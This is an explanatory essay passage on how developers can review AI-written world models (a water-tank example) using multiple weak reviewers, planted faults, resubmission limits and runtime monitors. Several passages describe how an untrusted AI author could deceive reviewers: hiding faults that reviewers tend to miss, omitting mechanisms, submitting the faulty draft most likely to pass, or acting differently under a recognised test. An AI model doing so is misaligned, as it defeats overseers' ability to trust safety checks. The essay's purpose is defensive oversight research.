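The test's standard of truth is weak because it measures agreement with people, not whether the research would have succeeded. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The models also had no partner to discuss their choices with. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model clearly improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

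### Do several weak reviewers help?

Weak models are cheap, so developers could use several. Suppose each of five reviewers catches 30% of faulty world models and rejects 5% of sound ones. If they err independently, the chance that all five miss a fault is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so together they catch 83%. The chance that at least one rejects a sound model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Developers can reduce these false alarms by requiring more than one rejection:

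| Rule for rejecting a world model | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone rejects it | 30% | 5% |
| At least one of five rejects it | 83% | 23% |
| At least two of five reject it | 47% | 2% |
| At least three of five reject it | 16% | 0.1% |

Requiring two rejections works better than relying on a single reviewer on both measures. A majority vote catches fewer faults than one reviewer, because most reviewers miss most faults. The best rule depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If a second, slower review can clear a sound model within a day, developers can reasonably stop whenever any reviewer rejects the model.

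All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the five reviewers make identical errors, they catch 30% of faults together and reject 5% of sound models under any of these rules. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of all faults are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, but five together catch just under 50%, and even a hundred could never catch more than 50%. An untrusted author would do best to choose its faults from the invisible half.

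In Litvak's study of psychology papers, several AI systems together caught many more planted errors than the best one alone, but all missed the same few deletions. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that review is particularly effective when the reviewer and the author come from different model families, which suggests that related models miss the same kinds of errors.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful way to combine reviewers' judgments. Its system, Weaver, used 33 language models as reviewers. Some were general models that judged answers, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver had to pick a correct one.

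Across four benchmarks, Llama's first answer was correct 68.4% of the time. Picking the answer with the highest average score from ten leading reward models raised this only to 69.1%, but Weaver reached 87.7%. A perfect reviewer would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions none of Llama's 100 answers was correct. Part of Weaver's advantage over the simple average may come from having more reviewers. With the same reviewers, a weighted average was between 2.4 and 10.1 percentage points more accurate than a simple one.

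Weaver gives better reviewers more weight, and it estimates how good they are mostly from how often they agree. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, err independently and do better than chance, and each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. If a and b are the accuracies of A and B, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

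agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Weaver uses a more general version of it, along with correct labels for about 1% of the data.

Such a method can badly overrate reviewers that share errors, because it uses agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose developers replace B with a copy of C. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with A 66% of the time. The calculation now gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 66% for A, the best reviewer.

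Saad-Falcon and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem. Adding reviewers improved accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points over the best single reviewer, but each addition helped less than the one before. They attribute the shrinking gains to biases the reviewers share on hard examples. Asking the same reviewer repeatedly helped less than adding different ones.

Weaver's task was also easier than reviewing a world model. It only had to pick the best of 100 answers, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether a single model is good enough. If an untrusted author wrote 100 tank models and left storms out of all of them, the best of the 100 would still be unsafe. The capability gap wasn't large either, since many of the reviewers were about as big as the model that wrote the answers.

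Developers can make reviewers' errors more independent by using models from different companies, although they may not have many models they trust. Giving each reviewer a different job is likely to help more. One could work without seeing the author's world model and list the ways a tank can overflow, another could look up the rainfall, and a third could simulate storms in the world model. Even if all three reviewers are copies of one model, they rely on different evidence, so one may catch a fault that another misses. They would still share any gaps in that model's knowledge.

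### Reading a world model or running it

A reviewer can read a world model and its explanation, or run the model and compare the results with something the author doesn't control. Increases in the author's capability should affect these two checks differently.

A reviewer who reads the author's reasoning has to find the flaws in it, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that this gets harder as the reasoning becomes more coherent. Running the world model avoids this problem because the reviewer can compare its predictions with measurements. If the tank model predicts 94 litres and the gauge shows 99, the difference is 5 litres, however convincing the author's explanation was. The comparison takes a few lines of code, so the reviewer is already on the upper plateau for this part of the job.

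Anthropic relied on the same advantage when it built AI agents to correct specific failures in other models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and used a benchmark to test whether the correction worked. Anthropic considers such work comparatively safe to automate because it doesn't rely on a human judge who could be misled into accepting an agent's errors. An agent could still do well on the benchmark and fail at something the benchmark didn't measure.

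Running a world model to find its faults also becomes less effective as authors improve, because better authors fix the common faults and the remaining ones affect fewer conditions. A fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many random runs to find. The reviewer can make up for this with more computing time, without becoming more intelligent. Extra time doesn't similarly help a reviewer who reads the model but can't follow an argument, since rereading it tends to produce the same mistake.

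The table compares how different checks should fare against stronger authors. Only the entry for reading has direct experimental support, and the others follow from how the checks work.

| Check | What the result depends on | Effect of a stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and explanation | Whether the reviewer can see through the author's reasoning | The catch rate falls, and repeating the check helps little |
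| Run the model against fresh records | How many tests reach the fault | The catch rate falls if faults become rarer, but more or better tests can restore it |
| Compare it with a list of mechanisms written beforehand | The reviewer's own knowledge of the subject | The check still finds omissions that are on the list, but more of the remaining ones may be unknown to the reviewer |
| Check units and conserved quantities with a program | Whether the program covers that kind of fault | The program works as well as before, but the author makes fewer such faults |

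As the capability gap grows, review by running the world model should therefore degrade more slowly than review by reading it, at least for faults that appear in conditions the reviewer can test. Many of the most worrying faults appear only in conditions the reviewer can't test, such as storms worse than any on record. To catch those, the reviewer has to know something about tanks, so a large gap in knowledge remains a serious problem.

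The choice of tests can also make the capability gap matter again. If a reviewer asks the author which conditions to test, or picks them after reading the author's explanation, the author's reasoning influences the result.

### Estimating the limit for one reviewer

Developers could estimate how large a capability gap a particular reviewer can tolerate, though no single number of points can describe the gap for review in general. They would ask several AI authors of increasing ability to model systems whose correct models the developers already know, such as games or simulated tanks. The same reviewer would judge all the results. The developers would then plot the reviewer's catch rate against the authors' skill at the task, holding the false alarm rate fixed.

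Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the faults in one AI author's world models. If the results followed the Elo formula, the reviewer would catch 56% of the faults from an author 200 points stronger at the task, and 29% from one 400 points stronger. Developers who needed a catch rate of at least 50% could accept an author up to about 240 points stronger than the first.

Estimates of a reviewer's catch rate would be least reliable where developers need them most, for a frontier author stronger than any they have tested. They could include that author in the test, but it might behave differently if it recognised a system with a known answer. They would also have to include deliberate faults, because a catch rate for unintentional mistakes may be too optimistic. They would need to plot catch rate against capability gap separately for each kind of fault, because a reviewer that finds wrong units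 in the work of a far stronger author may still miss most of the omissions of an author no better than itself.

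## What does it mean when a world model passes review?

A pass makes a serious fault less likely, by an amount that depends on the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose 20 of every 100 world models have a serious fault, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It passes 8 of the 20 faulty models and 72 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 80 models that pass, 8 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 10%.

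Now suppose the reviewer catches this kind of fault only 20% of the time, as it might with a missing mechanism. It passes 16 of the 20 faulty models and the same 72 sound ones. The chance of a fault after a pass is 16/88, or 18%, so the developers learn little from the pass.

The same calculation works for any reviewer if the chances are written as odds:

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

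If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and a pass carries no information, so a high catch rate alone doesn't make a pass informative. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of computer-chip designs, each with a correct and a faulty version. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but also 41% of the correct ones. If 20% of designs were faulty, a design it passed would have a 10% chance of being faulty, the same as one passed by the reviewer above, whose catch rate is only 60%. A design passed by Claude Haiku 5.5, which missed 3.5% of faulty designs and rejected 1.8% of correct ones, would have a less than 1% chance of being faulty.

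### Measuring a reviewer with planted faults

Developers can't measure a catch rate by counting the faults a reviewer missed in real world models, because nobody knows about those faults. They can plant known faults instead. Software engineers do this to find out how good their tests are, and call it mutation testing. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, describe the procedure:

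1. Make copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "at most 7" instead of "at most 8".
2. Run all the tests on the original and on every copy.
3. Count the share of altered copies that fail at least one test.
4. Examine the copies that passed, and write new tests for the faults they contain.

Engineers have used mutation testing on simulations of machines since 2005, according to *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (2026). To measure a reviewer this way, developers would give it a mix of altered and unaltered world models and record which ones it rejects.

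Zadorojniy and colleagues applied the method to AI-written models for planning problems, such as how much a factory should produce. One factory makes housings and brackets. Each item takes an hour of inspection, and the factory has 8 inspection hours a day. A housing also takes two hours on a machine and a bracket takes one, and the factory has 10 machine hours a day. If a housing earns $120 and a bracket $90, the best plan is 2 housings and 6 brackets, which uses all 8 inspection hours. A model that wrongly limits inspection to 7 hours gives a different plan, so the test exposes the fault. But if the profits are $140 and $60, the best plan is 5 housings and no brackets, which uses only 5 inspection hours. The faulty model gives the same plan, so it passes.

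In this study, AI agents wrote tests that caught 69% or 76% of the planted faults, depending on which language models the agents used. In a small check on nine world models from a different set-up, both wrong models failed, but so did two of the seven correct ones.

The number of planted faults limits how precisely the catch rate can be measured. A formula in the paper implies that, with 95% confidence, 200 independent trials put the measured rate within about 10 percentage points of the true one, and about 740 trials put it within 5.

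The kinds of fault used to test a reviewer matter as much as their number. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted 11 kinds of fault in diagrams of the things in a system, their properties and their relationships. Three language models compared the diagrams with written descriptions and caught 82% of the faults overall. They caught 96% to 98% of unrelated additions but only 62% to 73% of removed elements. A test containing only unrelated additions would have made these reviewers look almost perfect.

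Delcourt and colleagues also show why the test has to include unaltered models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex each found about 87% of the planted faults, but human experts judged 64% of GPT-5.3-Codex's criticisms of unaltered diagrams valid, compared with only 36% of GPT-5-mini's. A reviewer that makes many complaints is more likely to hit on a planted fault by luck.

Developers should also check the reasons for each rejection. In Mahmud's study, Llama correctly explained the fault in only 41% of the faulty designs, although it rejected 74% of them. If a reviewer rejects a world model for the wrong reason, the author may change the wrong part and leave the real fault in place.

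The planted faults need checking too. Mahmud removed six pairs of designs because the "faulty" version worked correctly and had failed its test only because of a quirk of the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults the reviewers appeared to miss. For the water tank, raising the maximum inflow from 4 to 5 litres a minute doesn't affect the proof, because the open valve drains 6. Developers can rerun the verifier with each planted fault to find out which faults change the safety conclusion.

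### Why the measured rate may be too high

Reviewers tend to catch planted faults more often than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. The natural faults were mistakes that language models had made while writing designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible symbol, while a language model's own mistake sits inside code written to look right.

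Reviewers can do much worse on real faults than on planted ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that language models reviewing software changes had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted faults and 0.066 on real ones. The planted faults were small, familiar and unambiguous, unlike the real ones. Planted faults are still useful when nobody knows what the real faults are. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites research by Just and colleagues, who found that tests that catch more planted faults also tend to catch more real ones, though the correlation has limits.

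An untrusted author can also choose a fault that the reviewer is likely to miss. Suppose half of the planted faults are wrong numbers, which the reviewer always catches, and half are missing mechanisms, which it catches 20% of the time. Its measured catch rate is 60%. But an author that wants a fault to get past the reviewer will leave out a mechanism, so the reviewer will have only a 20% chance of catching it. Developers who don't trust the author should therefore use the lowest catch rate among the kinds of fault that could change the safety conclusion.

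They could also ask another strong model to plant faults that are hard to notice, and measure the catch rate on those. This gives a more realistic figure, but the other model may be worse at hiding faults than the world model's author, or may not use its full ability.

The starting chance of a fault is uncertain for the same reason. The 20% estimate of that chance might come from a record of honest mistakes, which is weak evidence about an author that intends to deceive. If the developers think there is a 50% chance that the author has planted a fault of the kind the reviewer catches 20% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 47%.

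### Submitting until something passes

A faulty model that passes 40% of the time has a good chance of getting through if its author can keep submitting it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in three is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

A faulty model that is reviewed ten times has a chance of over 99% of passing at least once. If developers know only that a model passed within three attempts, the chance that it is faulty is 16%, compared with 10% for a model that passed on its first attempt. If they know that it failed twice and then passed, the chance is 80%, because a sound model would seldom fail twice. Developers therefore learn little from a pass unless they know how many times the model failed before it.

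In practice, repeated reviews by the same language model are far from independent. Mahmud had three models judge each design five times, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of designs. An author would therefore gain little by resubmitting an unchanged world model to the same reviewer, and developers would learn little more from three of that reviewer's verdicts than from one.

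Most authors would revise a rejected model or write a new one. If each new draft has the same 20% chance of a serious fault, a draft that passes has a 10% chance of one, however many drafts failed before it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about language models that write programs until one passes an imperfect set of tests. Extra attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

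An author that can see or predict the results can improve its score by choosing which draft to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar problem in language model rankings, where companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) measured what happens when people rely more heavily on an imperfect judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 32 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the best without running them. The researchers then ran the programs and compared the judge's choice with the best one available. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, its choices achieved 84% of the possible score with 2 programs to choose from, but 73% with 32. The score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger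 judge, fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

In a much simpler experiment, a basic statistical model judged tiny programs. As the number of programs it could choose from grew, the true quality of its choices rose until about 512 programs and then fell, although the scores it gave those choices kept rising. In a richer version, the true quality levelled off instead of falling.

The most relevant result for untrusted authors is that a weaker judge can badly overrate programs that weren't written to deceive it. From each set of 32 honest attempts, Reddy M and Karmakar picked the program the judge had overrated most. On average, the judge scored that program 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI author could similarly write 32 ordinary tank models, work out which have serious faults, and submit the faulty one most likely to pass.

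Developers can limit this in several ways:

- They can allow only a few submissions, and count drafts that the author tried out on copies of the reviewer.
- They can require the author to explain every change, so that it can't simply keep rewording the same model.
- They can keep some records and planned tests in reserve, and use them only once, on the final version.
- They can reveal less about the results. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a scoring system for machine-learning competitions that counts a new entry as an improvement only if it beats the previous best by a significant margin. Competitors then learn less about the hidden test data from small changes in their scores.

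An honest author still needs to know what was wrong, so the reviewer should name the missing mechanism even if it keeps the failed test cases secret.

Developers can also improve the reviewer by comparing its verdicts with actual outcomes. Reddy M and Karmakar used the results of running the programs to train a small model that corrects the judge's scores, which reduced the average error in those scores by 59%. Just showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made it worse.

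### What a pass means for the safety proof

A proof gives the probability of harm if the world model is right. The overall probability also depends on what happens if the world model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the relationship for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

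Suppose a verifier proves that the tank has at most a one-in-a-million chance of overflowing this year, and that the world model has passed review but still has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. If it is wrong, the tank has a 1% chance of overflowing. Then

P(overflow) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The real risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the proved bound, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Halving the chance of a serious fault in the model would therefore halve the risk, while tightening the bound to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference.

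To support an overall claim of about one in a million, the chance that the model is wrong would have to fall to about one in 10,000. If that chance starts at 20% and the reviewer has a false alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer needs a catch rate of about 99.96%. To be 95% confident of that rate, developers would need to plant about 8,300 faults, and the reviewer would have to catch every one. Even then, the result might not hold for faults chosen to escape notice.

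Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate, or its calculation contains a mistake. A proof checker nearly eliminates the risk of a calculation mistake. But if that risk was 1% and the chance of a bad model was 10%, eliminating it raises the chance that the argument is sound only from 89% to 90%.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is extremely low, almost any correction raises it, although for ordinary risks a flaw could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower than the estimate. They recommend adding a second, independent argument, which helps even though every argument might be flawed. Engineers might stand the tank in a basin with its own drain, so that an overflow does no damage. If the arguments for the tank and the basin are independent and each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance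 that both are flawed is only 1%. They would not be independent if the same rainfall figure determined the size of both drains, because an error in that figure could make both arguments wrong.

Errors also build up over time. If the model's chance of error, ε, is 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues puts the chance that the proof holds in the real world at no less than

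0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The proof gives no assurance about the other 63% of cases. This doesn't mean that the system fails in all of them, because many errors are harmless. To raise the bound to 99%, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Developers would need about 300,000 randomly chosen steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε is that low.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running the AI system for a limited time and then verifying it again before it continues. With 100 steps instead of 1,000, the bound is about 90%. But over ten such periods the bound is again 37%, unless the developers use what they learn in each period to correct the world model.

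### Checking the world model while the system runs

Review can continue after the AI system starts work. In run-time monitoring, software compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and moves the system to a safe mode if they disagree. Ammann includes this in the Safeguarded AI programme as an additional layer of defence. Some of the monitoring can come with a proof. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) uses ModelPlex, a method that automatically turns a verified model into a check on successive measurements. The safety proof still applies as long as the check succeeds.

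Suppose the tank holds 50 litres with the valve closed, and the world model predicts that at most 4 litres will flow in during the next minute. A storm brings 9 litres, so the level reaches 59 instead of the predicted maximum of 54. The monitor opens the valve and calls an engineer. The level still rises by 3 litres a minute, because the valve drains only 6, but the engineer has 13 minutes before the tank overflows. If the same storm starts when the tank holds 90 litres, the monitor detects the mismatch at 99, and the tank overflows in the next minute. The monitor detects the mismatch equally quickly in both cases, but in the second its warning comes too late for the engineer to act.

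Monitors can give earlier warnings by predicting danger. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns shortly before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit, with a bound on how often it misses. It worked better with predictions of the aircraft's motion than with current measurements alone. The researchers set it up using 50 examples of unsafe flights, but nobody could collect that many examples of a catastrophe.

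A world model that predicts probabilities is harder to monitor. Suppose it gives the drain a 1% chance of being blocked on any day, when the real figure is 5%. A single blocked day wouldn't prove the model wrong, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. It can start with a score of 1 and, each day, multiply the score by the probability of that day's observation under the 5% figure divided by its probability under the 1% figure. A blocked day multiplies the score by 5, and a clear day by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the model is right, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the real figure is 5%, the score takes nearly four months, on average, to reach 100.

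This is an anytime-valid test, meaning its false alarm rate holds no matter when someone looks at the result. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) warns that detection can be slow when the errors are small or the system rarely visits the affected states. It also points out that any single model learned from limited data is unlikely to match reality exactly. A monitor should therefore test whether reality fits any of a range of plausible models.

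The safe mode needs as much thought as the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so the car needs a backup system that can stop it. They suggest giving the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions. Otherwise, one fault could defeat both systems. For example, if the tank's safe mode is to open the valve, it won't help when the drain is blocked.

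Safe modes also have drawbacks. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that always keeps a fallback plan available. Its monitor sometimes triggered the plan when nothing would have gone wrong, and the system had no way to return to normal operation afterwards.

Run-time monitoring fails when the first sign of an error is the harm itself. If an AI system releases a dangerous organism because its world model wrongly predicted that the organism would die outdoors, detecting the error afterwards won't contain the organism. Monitoring also fails if the AI system moves from harmless conditions to disastrous ones in a single step, or if no sensor measures what is going wrong. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring the critical assumptions as well as the predictions. For the tank, a sensor in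 the drain could detect leaves before the next storm. But this helps only with assumptions that somebody has identified, and a monitor can't make up for a review that missed a sudden and irreversible danger.

### What a review report should contain

A bare "pass" hides most of what a user of the world model needs to know. Oefinger and colleagues propose a scale for how far people should rely on simulators as evidence of safety. They designed it for AI models that simulate the world by generating video, in any branch of robotics, but most of it carries over to other world models:

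| Level | What developers must show | Equivalent for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The output looks realistic | The program runs and gives believable water levels |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different results | Opening the valve changes the predicted level |
| L2 | Predictions are valid within declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator rejects anything outside them | Predictions match the gauge for rainfall up to 30 millimetres a day |
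| L3 | When something goes wrong, people can tell whether the simulator or the AI system under test was at fault | Engineers can trace an overflow to a wrong inflow figure or to a bad decision by the controller |
| L4 | Good results in the simulator predict good results in reality | Controllers that do well in the model also do well on real tanks |

A simulator must meet each level before it can qualify for the next, and its results count as evidence of safety only at L4, within the declared conditions. The two driving simulators that Oefinger and colleagues tested both met L1. On average, one stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds and the other for 3.2 seconds. These times measure only part of L2, because the researchers didn't compare the simulators' reactions with real physics.

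Oefinger and colleagues wrote their scale for simulators that might be wrong by accident. For a world model by an untrusted author, a review report would also need to cover the reviewer and the history of the submission. A useful report on the tank model might contain:

- the exact version of the model, and the specification and conditions the review covered
- where the evidence came from, such as the reviewer's own rain gauge, and how many storms it included
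- the reviewer's catch rate for each kind of fault, whether the faults were planted, natural or chosen to escape notice, and its false alarm rate
- the number of drafts the author submitted, and why the earlier ones failed
- the assumptions that nobody could confirm, such as how often leaves block the drain
- the estimated chance of a remaining serious fault, and the overall risk of an overflow once that chance is included
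- the observations that would cancel the pass, such as an inflow above 10 litres a minute, and what the system should do if they occur

The estimated chance of a remaining fault will often be little more than an informed guess. It is still worth stating, because without it people are more likely to treat that chance as zero and quote the proof's one-in-a-million figure as the real risk.

Some world models can never reach L4. A model of a global pandemic, for example, can't be compared with hundreds of real pandemics the way a tank model can be compared with hundreds of real tanks. The report on such a model should give the highest level the evidence supports, and the developers then have to decide whether that is enough for their intended use.
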